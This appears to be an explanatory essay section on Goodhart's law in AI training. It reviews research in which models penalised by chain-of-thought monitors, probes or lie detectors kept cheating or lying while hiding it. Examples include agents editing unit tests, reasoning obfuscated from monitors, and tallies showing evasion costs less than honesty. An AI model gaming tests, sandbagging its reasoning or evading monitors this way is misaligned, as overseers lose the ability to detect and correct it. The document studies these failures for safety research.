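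### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers call a related problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The causal diagrams from medicine describe how a treatment is connected to a marker, and the paper adds what happens as somebody optimizes the marker more strongly.

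Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever a measure is imperfect. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest measurement favours both a high value of the goal and lucky noise. Suppose a company uses a probe to measure honesty in many checkpoints, and honesty and the probe's error both follow bell curves of the same width. A checkpoint that reads 2 points better than average will then be only 1 point more honest than average, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone and describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat. Anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the reading, and the checkpoint with the best reading is still a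 sensible choice.

That reassurance depends on extreme errors being rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal decides which one applies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse a case that is easy to follow. Let the reward be U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, and keep only the answers for which U exceeds a threshold t. If X is sufficiently heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, then

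E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows

and strict selection ends up with answers of merely average quality. Nearly every extreme value of U comes from an extreme error. If the error has thin enough tails and V has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected answers grows without bound instead.

A probe's score lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent this failure. The input to σ is unbounded, so a developer who trains on it directly loses that protection. Even with a bounded score, many answers can come close to the best possible score, and the score does little to favour the honest ones among them.

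Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for. In a medical case, bone density under fluoride treatment was a fair guide to fractures except in the densest bones, where it was a bad one. A probe can fail in the same way. Researchers fit its dividing line to activations from one version of a model, but training can move the activations far outside the range of those examples, where the probe still returns a number but no labelled example supports it.

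In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the system in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The simplest form is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, such as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything more. Intervening on a step between the goal and the measure has a similar effect. If lying tends to make the coding model write evasively, and a monitor detects the evasive wording, then training the model to avoid that wording lowers the monitor's score while the lying continues.

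*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example that does not involve a model's internals. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and training on it then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal Goodhart can occur even when the developer has misunderstood nothing. The probe may have been accurate on every answer until the company trained on it.

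Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the story, the agent starts to vary a cause of the measure that nobody had considered because it was constant in the original data. Gradient descent can do this without an agent, for example by moving activations along a direction that happened not to vary among the labelled examples. The full adversarial case also requires the model itself to have a goal that training threatens, to know something about the signal, and to behave so as to get a good reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because the models it studied were not powerful enough for such strategies. That reason is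 much weaker now that models are far more capable.

How a signal enters training determines which mechanisms can occur. Selection is enough for regressional and extremal Goodhart, so both can occur when the signal is used to filter data or choose among checkpoints. Adding the probe's score to the loss, or using it as a reward, also makes causal Goodhart possible, because training then changes the model in response to the score. A model with its own aims could undermine any of these uses by behaving well wherever it expected someone to take a reading. These kinds of Goodhart overlap in practice, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. A gradient step that pushes activations into an unfamiliar range is both causal and extremal.

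### A search aimed at the measuring device

Drug developers also select on markers. The companies that developed CETP blockers would have dropped a compound that did not raise HDL. But they wanted to raise the HDL in patients' blood, and nobody searched for a compound that would make the laboratory test give a falsely high reading. Some substances do interfere with laboratory tests, but normally by accident.

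A gradient through a probe does not reflect this distinction. The penalty term contains only the probe's score, so a weight change that lowers the score by 0.01 counts the same whether it reduces deception or shifts the activations away from w. Training also searches far more possibilities than a chemist does. The chemist chooses among a limited number of molecules, usually with a biological reason to expect each one to work, and the molecule stays the same throughout the trial. A training run adjusts the whole model to the probe's score thousands of times.

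The drugs in the previous section therefore show how a marker can fail when nobody was trying to move the marker alone. Their record can't tell us how often interpretability signals would fail under direct optimisation, and that rate could well be higher. The comparison is closer when the optimisation is weaker. For example, picking the best of ten checkpoints by their deception scores is fairly similar to picking the best of ten drugs by their effect on cholesterol.

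### Comparing the costs

A search for anything that lowers the reading might find honesty rather than obfuscation, if honesty loses less reward or is easier to reach. Suppose the coding model deceives, and the probe's penalty reduces its reward by p, averaged over its reports. Dropping the deception would reduce its task reward by 0.4, because it would have to admit failures. Changing only the reading would reduce its reward by 0.1, because the altered activations would slightly disturb its other work. A developer may also apply a KL penalty that increases the loss from changing the reading by 0.5. The table shows the reward lost under each option, and names the option with the smallest loss at the end.

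| Penalty p | KL charge on changing the reading | Change nothing | Drop the deception | Change only the reading | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Change only the reading |
| 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Change only the reading |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Change nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Drop the deception |

Without a KL penalty, changing the reading is the only change that increases the model's reward at p = 0.3. At p = 0.5 both changes increase it, but changing the reading still yields 0.3 more, and would do so even if the company raised p to 5 or 50. A larger p strengthens the incentive to change the score but doesn't affect which change yields more reward. In this example the KL penalty does affect that, and at p = 0.5 it makes dropping the deception the best option.

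The example assumes that the KL penalty applies to evasion but not to the honest alternative, which will often be false. If the probe reads the model's own activations, and the model can shift them without changing what it writes, the KL penalty is zero and evasion still reduces the reward by 0.1. The penalty applies when evasion requires changing the text, as it does with a monitor that reads the chain of thought or a probe that runs on a frozen copy of the original model. With β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a KL divergence of 5, which means the trained model is typically about 150 times as likely as the reference model to produce the text it writes.

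A KL penalty favours honesty only to the extent that the reference model is honest, because honesty also incurs a KL penalty if the reference is deceptive. When the reference deceives in 60% of its reports, a model that never deceives has a divergence of at least log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. At β = 0.1 that adds 0.09, so honesty reduces the model's score by 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 penalty for deceiving. If the reference deceives in 90% of its reports, honesty reduces the score by 0.63, and the model scores best by continuing to deceive and incurring the 0.5 penalty.

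Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance. Suppose the reference model produces an answer with a reward of 1,000 once in a million tries. Raising that to once in a thousand adds about 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence below 0.01. If the model also produces an answer with a reward of a million once in a trillion tries, raising that to once in a million adds the same amount with a much smaller KL divergence. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so this is more a concern for future rewards than for present ones.

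The table also treats each change as all or nothing, but a change can be partial. A model may lose little reward by giving up some lies, because it could have done those tasks honestly, and lose much more by giving up others. Training may then remove the first kind and hide the second, leaving the model more honest than before but less honest than its score suggests.

Each step of gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss. Training may therefore never reach a low-loss solution if the loss has to rise first on the way there, and may settle on a higher-loss solution that was downhill from the start. The order of changes also matters, because once the reading has fallen, the penalty is gone and nothing is left to train the deception out of the model.

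Reinforcement learning is also limited to strengthening what the model already produces at least occasionally. If four in ten of the coding model's reports are honest and only one in a hundred thousand deceives in words that the probe misses, training may make the model honest before it ever comes across the easier option of evading the probe.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment in which such costs were explicit. Their scheme valued a lie that a detector missed at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a lie that the detector caught at −1. If the detector catches a share q of lies, a lie told at random earns on average

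2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

which beats the truth only when q is below one third. Yet the models they trained by reinforcement learning lied in the great majority of answers whenever the detector had caught less than about 70% of the lies in the data. The formula assumes that a model cannot choose its lies. A model that has learned which wordings the detector misses earns close to 2 each time, and truthfulness then loses however many ordinary lies the detector would have caught. When the detector caught about 90% of the lies, the models mostly told the truth, although an undetected lie was still worth twice as much. Cundy and Gleave think that so few undetected lies remained in the data that the learned reward did not pick up on them.

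## Training that changed the reading and not the model

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025) reports an OpenAI experiment similar to the coding example. The researchers penalised an agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. They could also detect cheating without reading the chain of thought, so they could compare the monitor's findings with the agent's behaviour.

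### A penalty on the chain of thought

During one of OpenAI's frontier training runs, a GPT-4o monitor caught 60% of the instances of the two widespread hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the agent's reasoning.

For the penalty experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced agent and made cheating easy. As in the frontier run, the agent earned its reward by making every unit test pass. They told the agent in the prompt not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. Afterward, they restored the original tests and reran them. They counted it as cheating if the code had passed the edited tests but failed any of the originals. This label doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so it measures the target independently of the signal. It misses other hacks, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so the true rate of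 cheating may be higher.

They first trained an agent without a penalty. The agent cheated steadily more often, and by halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that saw only its reasoning caught nearly all of the cheating. The monitor did not change during training, but it caught a larger share because the agent increasingly spelled out its plans to cheat.

A second agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. This agent solved more tasks honestly than the first one throughout training, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated fairly often, and by the end the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

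The penalty reduced cheating, but it reduced the monitor's flag rate far more. A developer with only the monitor would have seen a flag rate near zero and could easily have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The unpenalised agent behaved worse but was easier to fix, because developers could see from its reasoning that something was wrong and often what it was.

The gains at low pressure came early in training, before the pressure had built up. Baker and colleagues did not compare a small penalty with a large one. At first the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its cheating began to rise quickly. A developer with the label from the original tests could have stopped there and kept the benefit, but the monitor's output alone would not have shown when to stop.

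The same monitor did better as a filter on finished answers. The researchers let each agent try a task up to 32 times and kept the first solution that the monitor accepted. The unpenalised agent's rate of cheating among accepted solutions stayed low after the penalised agent's had begun to rise. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts, which is inconvenient but hard for a developer to miss.

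Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating could go unnoticed only because the monitor in this experiment could not see the agent's actions. They add that an agent might need to reason explicitly to carry out more complicated hacks, but they expected this need to offer less protection as models became able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

### The same score in very different models

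Baker and colleagues compared one penalised agent with one unpenalised agent. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) repeated their own training runs, changing only the random seed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short Python problems. Each prompt included one test, and the reward depended on that test. They kept two more tests per problem out of training and counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a held-out one, so they also measured the target separately. Most of the hacks they reviewed from the run without a monitor just returned the visible test's expected value.

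A model can settle on that shortcut before doing any real reasoning. Zhou and Tao therefore used a signal that estimates how early in its reasoning the model commits to its final program. One version checks five points in the reasoning, and the other only one, a quarter of the way through. On answers from a model trained without a monitor, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then penalised high scores during training.

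| Signal in the reward | Seed | Median score after training | Hacks | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | single run | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five-point version | 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five-point version | 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five-point version | 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One-point version | 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One-point version | 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One-point version | 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

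All six penalised models had a median score of zero, although their hacking rates ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were no better at identifying the models that hacked most. With the one-point version, the model that hacked in 93% of its answers had a lower average score (0.02) than the two that hacked far less (0.13 and 0.15).

The penalty may not explain the three better runs, because Zhou and Tao had only one run without a monitor to compare them with. Hacking might also have taken over in those runs with longer training, as it did in the other penalised runs at steps 40, 54 and 96 out of 120. The penalty was also unusually easy to avoid, because it applied only to answers that scored above the average of the eight answers to the same prompt. We can't tell from this experiment how often a penalty of this kind works, but it does show that the score could not distinguish the runs where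 hacking was rare from those where it was nearly universal.

Zhou and Tao also tried a probe, which failed because they read it at a different position from the one where they had validated it. Its AUROC was 0.78 on activations at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an added exchange in which the model confirms that it responded truthfully. At that position the score was about one billionth from the first recorded step. The probe had stopped being informative before training could teach the models anything, so this was not obfuscation. A developer looking only at the score would have seen a perfect result, although all three models ended up hacking in at least 95% of their answers.

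Other studies have rewarded models directly for defeating probes. Zhou and Tao cite results in which the models learned to do this without changing their outward behaviour.

Obfuscation may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its chain of thought, then trained it further to make its reasoning easier to monitor. Hacking fell substantially, and the share of solutions that also passed held-out tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The second round thus changed the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning. But developers will only think to run it if they have found out about the hacking by some means other than the monitor.

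### Earlier cases, 2019 to 2022

Well before language models wrote out their reasoning, Heo, Joo and Moon trained image classifiers to change their saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the answer. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), they fine-tuned the classifiers with an extra loss term that depended on the map. The maps changed radically across the whole validation set, while accuracy hardly fell. The change also carried over to attribution methods that were not in the loss, so a second method of the same general kind would have been a poor check.

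A classifier could keep its accuracy but start to rely on different parts of the picture, so unchanged accuracy does not show that a new map is wrong. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues addressed this problem in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020). They studied attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, which many researchers at the time read as an explanation of the model's answers. They trained models to put little attention on certain words, such as those that reveal a person's gender, and showed that the models still relied on those words. In a study with human participants, the altered weights led people to believe that a biased model was ignoring gender.

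Both teams set out to produce misleading explanations. Their results show that training can do this with little change to the model's predictions, but not how often it would happen by accident. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), Anders, Pasliev and colleagues explained why explanations can change while predictions stay the same. Real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, but a gradient also depends on how the classifier would respond just outside that part, where no data constrain it. They proved that for any classifier, another exists that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different maps. They also found that maps are harder to manipulate if one discards the part of the gradient that points away from realistic pictures.

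The other early case involved a change to the design of a model, with no penalty and no wish to mislead. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to build language models whose individual neurons would be easier to interpret. A neuron here is one entry in a layer's list of activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The team replaced the usual activation function with

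SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

which keeps a few large values and shrinks the many small ones, and so encourages the model to give each concept its own neuron. Evaluators who did not know which model they were looking at could quickly find a plausible interpretation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

But the models performed well only when a normalisation step followed the new function. The paper gives evidence that this step let some information through in features spread thinly across many neurons. The new function would shrink these features to small values, and the normalisation would then scale them back up. They had been hard to interpret before, and the new design may have made them harder still. The evaluators' score could not reflect this because it covered only what individual neurons responded to. Nobody had an independent count of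 all the features in the model, so the rise from 35% to 60% could not establish that people understood more of it.

Anthropic's researchers later moved away from this approach. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues wrote that counterexamples had persuaded them that encouraging sparse activations would not stop neurons from responding to several things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for features in a trained model without changing it.

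### When only the output is penalised

One response to the OpenAI experiment is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward and penalise only bad outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at ICLR 2026, shows that a model trained this way can still produce reasoning that looks safe when its behaviour is not. The paper identifies two mechanisms.

The first is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

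The second follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely. In a common form of the method, each answer receives a single number A, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. The update is then proportional to

A · Σ ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

and the sum covers every token the model wrote, including the reasoning. Suppose the coding model openly plans to rig the tests in half of its attempts and reasons blandly in the other half. A monitor that sees only the final report flags 60% of the reports that follow open planning and 20% of those that follow bland reasoning, and each flag costs one point. The average loss is 0.4, so attempts with open planning have an average A of −0.2, and those with bland reasoning have +0.2. Training then makes bland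 reasoning more common, although no monitor ever read it. This would be a real improvement if bland reasoning led to fewer rigged tests, but the update is the same if it leads only to more reassuring reports.

The paper also introduces two mitigations aimed at these mechanisms. Compared with regular training, they achieve what it calls a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, meaning that neither has to get worse for the other to improve. This suggests that developers can reduce spillover without losing performance, though not necessarily eliminate it.

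Spillover also affects harmless habits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained on creative writing with a learned reward, a type that usually scores only the final response. By the end of training, 59% of the model's reasoning traces named the online forum that the writing prompts came from, up from 1% at the start. Nobody had reason to want this in the reasoning, so it is fairly clear evidence that rewarding responses can also change the reasoning that precedes them.

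A reward can produce uninformative reasoning even without a penalty for looking unsafe. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two equally good responses, and the reward favoured whichever came from a Gemini model. In the third, a program earned the reward only if it passed some of its tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

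The models with the wrong rewards hacked in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the comparison models. Yan and Hewitt identified hacks by counting words, comparing scores and running tests, without relying on the models' reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

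Not all of this is concealment, because the untrained models had no habit of announcing these hacks for training to suppress. A model can learn to write long answers without reasoning about length, just as it learns grammar. Yan and Hewitt's remedy fits this explanation. They had another language model infer from examples what the reward favoured, put its description into the prompt during training, and taught the model being trained to mention it. The monitor then caught 85% of the hacks, though on the comparison task it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. Hacking fell only from 87% to 79%, so in most cases the training made the signal more accurate without changing the behaviour.

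### Readings that change without any pressure

Probes can fail after training that has nothing to do with them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites a study in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The reward did not involve the probe, but after training, the probe's average AUROC on tasks unlike those used to fit it was 0.376, which is worse than guessing. Jayabahu shows that a badly fitted probe can produce the same reading even if the model has neither learned to hide the truth nor stopped representing it.

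The demonstration uses a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The reward favours telling the truth to allies and the opposite to rivals. Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe using only conversations with allies, which is a realistic choice, since developers rarely have labelled examples of their own model deceiving. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the task calls for are always the same. The probe could be tracking either one, and no amount of testing on allies would settle which. With rivals the two are opposites, so

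AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that tracks the called-for answer will look like a truth probe that has gone into reverse.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied to rivals every time. Probes fitted to the trained model's conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on its conversations with rivals. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained information about the truth. The game fixes the true bit in advance, and the model's answers show whether it lied, so neither has to be inferred from a probe.

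The better probe had about twice as many examples, some of them labelled cases of deception, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. When Jayabahu pushed the lying model's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful, so the model probably does not use this direction to produce its answers. Jayabahu does not claim that badly chosen examples caused the failure that Taufeeque and colleagues found. The narrower conclusion is that a reading below chance is not enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

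Refitting a probe can also make a model appear to have changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts, with the weights unchanged, and fitted a new truth probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while those of a single frozen probe, fitted under another prompt, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.00. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.08 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

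Freezing the probe can also give misleading results. In a harder version of the game, the model must compare two quantities to work out the bit. A probe frozen from the simple game fell to an AUROC of 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the model's activations have moved, and refitting can change a probe so that it detects something else. Anyone comparing models before and after training should therefore report results from both, and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one probe isn't measuring what its name suggests.

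Chains of thought can also become less informative without a penalty. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two frontier reinforcement learning runs with 13 evaluations and found no material decline in monitorability, which rose in the early steps. OpenAI warned that it might still fall in larger runs, through indirect pressure or random drift from noisy gradients. OpenAI later reported lower monitorability in its Astra model than in earlier models, according to the system card quoted in the online essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

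OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the trend to ordinary development. Models that predict text better, and models with some newer architectures, can solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, but none of these causes requires training against a monitor.

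If a reading changes during training with a penalty, that is therefore weak evidence that the penalty changed it. Suppose the coding model's deception score falls from 0.6 to 0.1 over a week of penalised training, but would have fallen to 0.25 in the same week without the penalty. The penalty then accounts for only 0.15 of the drop. The rest might come from ordinary coding practice, or from drift that has made the probe less sensitive. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to train a second model without the penalty and measure actual deception in both models.

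The experiment by Baker and colleagues had both. Their unpenalised agent went through the same kind of training, and its reasoning became easier to monitor over time, so ordinary drift is a poor explanation for what happened to the penalised agent. Developers of frontier models will rarely have such a comparison, because they would have to pay for a second training run to produce a model they don't intend to release.

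## Training on internal signals that improved the model

Some models have behaved better after training on an internal signal. The most detailed account is *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. They work for Goodfire, which sells a platform for shaping models with interpretability and so benefits commercially from a good result. But the paper's appendix lists results for every run, and these show a smaller improvement than the headline figure.

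### Probe scores as a reward

Language models often invent details and state them as confidently as facts, which is called hallucination. Training it away is expensive because each claim has to be checked. The team estimated that 300 training steps would cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, as the grader. Grading with probes cost about $3,800.

To build the probes, the team collected Gemma's answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up twice. If the two checks disagreed, the team marked the claim as undecided. Gemini found 23% of the nearly 5 million claims unsupported. The team trained one probe to find where each claim starts and ends, and a second to predict Gemini's verdict from Gemma's activations. The second probe reached an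 AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers.

Two more probes supplied the reward. When a claim is flagged, Gemma can maintain it, retract it or correct it. The team asked the untrained Gemma to respond to 1.1 million false claims and had Gemini grade the retractions and corrections. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions, which are easier because the model only has to withdraw the right detail. The team then trained one probe to predict the grades of corrections and the other to predict the grades of retractions.

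During reinforcement learning, the first two probes flag every claim whose predicted chance of being false is at least 0.7, and the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma screens the responses. Illegible or overlong ones receive −0.2, and vague ones receive 0. The rest receive the success probability that the reward probe computes from the frozen copy's activations. Retractions have this reward multiplied by 0.65, so a retraction rated at 0.9 receives 0.59, less than a correction rated at 0.7. An adjustable penalty also keeps retractions to about 40% of responses. Training lasted 360 steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.02. At step 192 the team made the current model the new reference, so the KL penalty no longer counted any drift up to that point.

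Gemini also judged the results on 999 new questions. The table shows the average number of false claims left per answer, calculated from the paper's figures for three random seeds. A successful correction or retraction removes one false claim, and changing a true claim adds one.

| Model | Writing alone | With flagging and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| Trained Gemma | 15.8 | 7.6 |

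Using the probes to also choose the best of 32 responses each time lowers the last figure to 7.4, which is 58% below 17.5 and is the paper's headline result. But the untrained model already makes 31% fewer false claims with the same flagging and correction system, partly because inserting a correction into an answer makes the model more careful afterward. Training accounts for most of the remaining reduction. Without that system, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims.

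That 10% is still good evidence that the model changed. The reward applied only to responses to flagged claims, yet the first drafts improved. Trained Gemma's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Gemini compared whole answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of pairs. The team also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded responses, without the probe reward. First drafts did not improve in the one run they evaluated, so the graded responses alone don't seem to explain the result.

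The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the finished model, using largely the same prompts and tools. Gemini does not read activations, so a model could not improve its grade just by changing them. But if Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes will have learned to accept it too, and training will have favoured such claims. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand, which would catch gross errors but perhaps not a subtle shared bias.

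Other abilities mostly held up. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmarks moved by one point or less. About 3% of answers with inserted corrections broke down. In one, the model retracted its claim to know about a court case it was describing, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just said.

The appendix reports that training also made Gemma more likely to withdraw true claims that the probes wrongly flag, about one per answer. Gemma maintained 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards, because keeping a claim earned no reward, even when the claim was true. The headline figure counts these mistakes against the model. They are few because the probes are fairly precise, but a developer who used the trained model with a less precise detector would see many more true claims withdrawn.

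Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the frozen reward probes still worked after training. They used the probes to choose among 32 responses, running them on either the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Either way, the model properly handled about 55% of the false claims that the probes caught. This test might miss a reward probe that had lost most of its value, because choosing the best of 32 raised that share only from 52% to 55% after training, compared with 17% to 31% before. But the selection also raised the share of outright corrections from 17% to 23%, so the probes had probably kept some of their power. The flagging probes, which never supplied any reward, caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after it.

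The experiment by Prasad and colleagues shows that, over 360 steps, writing better corrections was easier for the model than writing bad ones that fooled the probes. On Goodfire's website, they conclude more generally that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support that claim, because the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained gained nothing by changing its own representations. On the same page, they call the result "only a first data point", which is a fair description.

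The probes were also better at choosing responses than the model's own written scores. When the team had the original Gemma write 256 responses and chose among them by probe score, 34% of the caught false claims were handled properly, compared with 22% when Gemma scored the responses in words. In an earlier version of the project, they trained a model on those written scores, and it hallucinated more. They lacked the resources to repeat that run with the final method, so it only suggests that signals from outside the model's internals can also be misleading.

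### Lie detectors that label the training data

Prasad and colleagues used one set of probes and one KL weight throughout. Cundy and Gleave, at FAR.AI, varied the accuracy of the lie detector, the training algorithm and the KL penalty. In their experiment, training rewarded undetected lies more than the truth.

The researchers built a data set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's assistant learns from its prompt that a fault led the app to recommend unsuitable content to children. A finance chief then asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. The prompt always contains the truth, so an answer that contradicts it is clearly deceptive.

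The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, then froze it and used it only to help label the rest. Each label recorded which of two answers a simulated reviewer preferred. The reviewer chose the lie over the truth about 5% of the time when the detector caught the lie and about 73% of the time when the detector missed it. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers and agreed with human labels in 91% of cases.

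| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | KL weight | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 68% | highest tested | close to 0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 0.1 | 15% |

The original Llama model deceived in about 22% of its answers, so the model that deceived in 8% was more honest than the original. The figures of 93%, 8% and 15% each come from a single model tested on 100 questions, but they fit the trend across the other runs.

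A more sensitive detector made the biggest difference, and sensitivity could be raised substantially with few added false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a threshold that wrongly flagged one truthful answer in a thousand, and about 91% at a threshold that wrongly flagged one in a hundred. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging more than a tenth of truthful answers.

The KL penalty mattered much more with the detector that caught 68% of lies than with the one that caught 91%. The reference model in these runs was already mostly honest, so penalising divergence from it favoured honesty.

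Direct preference optimisation trains on the stored pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The model doesn't generate answers during training, so it can't try out lies and learn which ones earn a high reward. With detectors of realistic accuracy, models trained this way deceived in fewer than 25% of their answers, and the strength of the KL penalty made no significant difference. But the method usually improves a model less than reinforcement learning does, so a developer would give up some performance to get less deception.

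Honesty in these experiments also depended on human review. A reviewer who knew the truth checked every flagged answer, so honest answers were never penalised because of false alarms. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave penalised flagged answers automatically. Models were still mostly honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but deception rose again when it caught more lies but also raised many false alarms.

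The large number of reviews makes it harder to credit the detector itself. Half the answers in the data set were lies, and the detector sent tens of thousands of them for review. Cundy and Gleave calculate that the same number of reviews, chosen at random, would also have rewarded truthfulness more than lying. They expect the detector to have a clear advantage over random review when lies are rarer, as is usual in practice, but they did not train models under those conditions.

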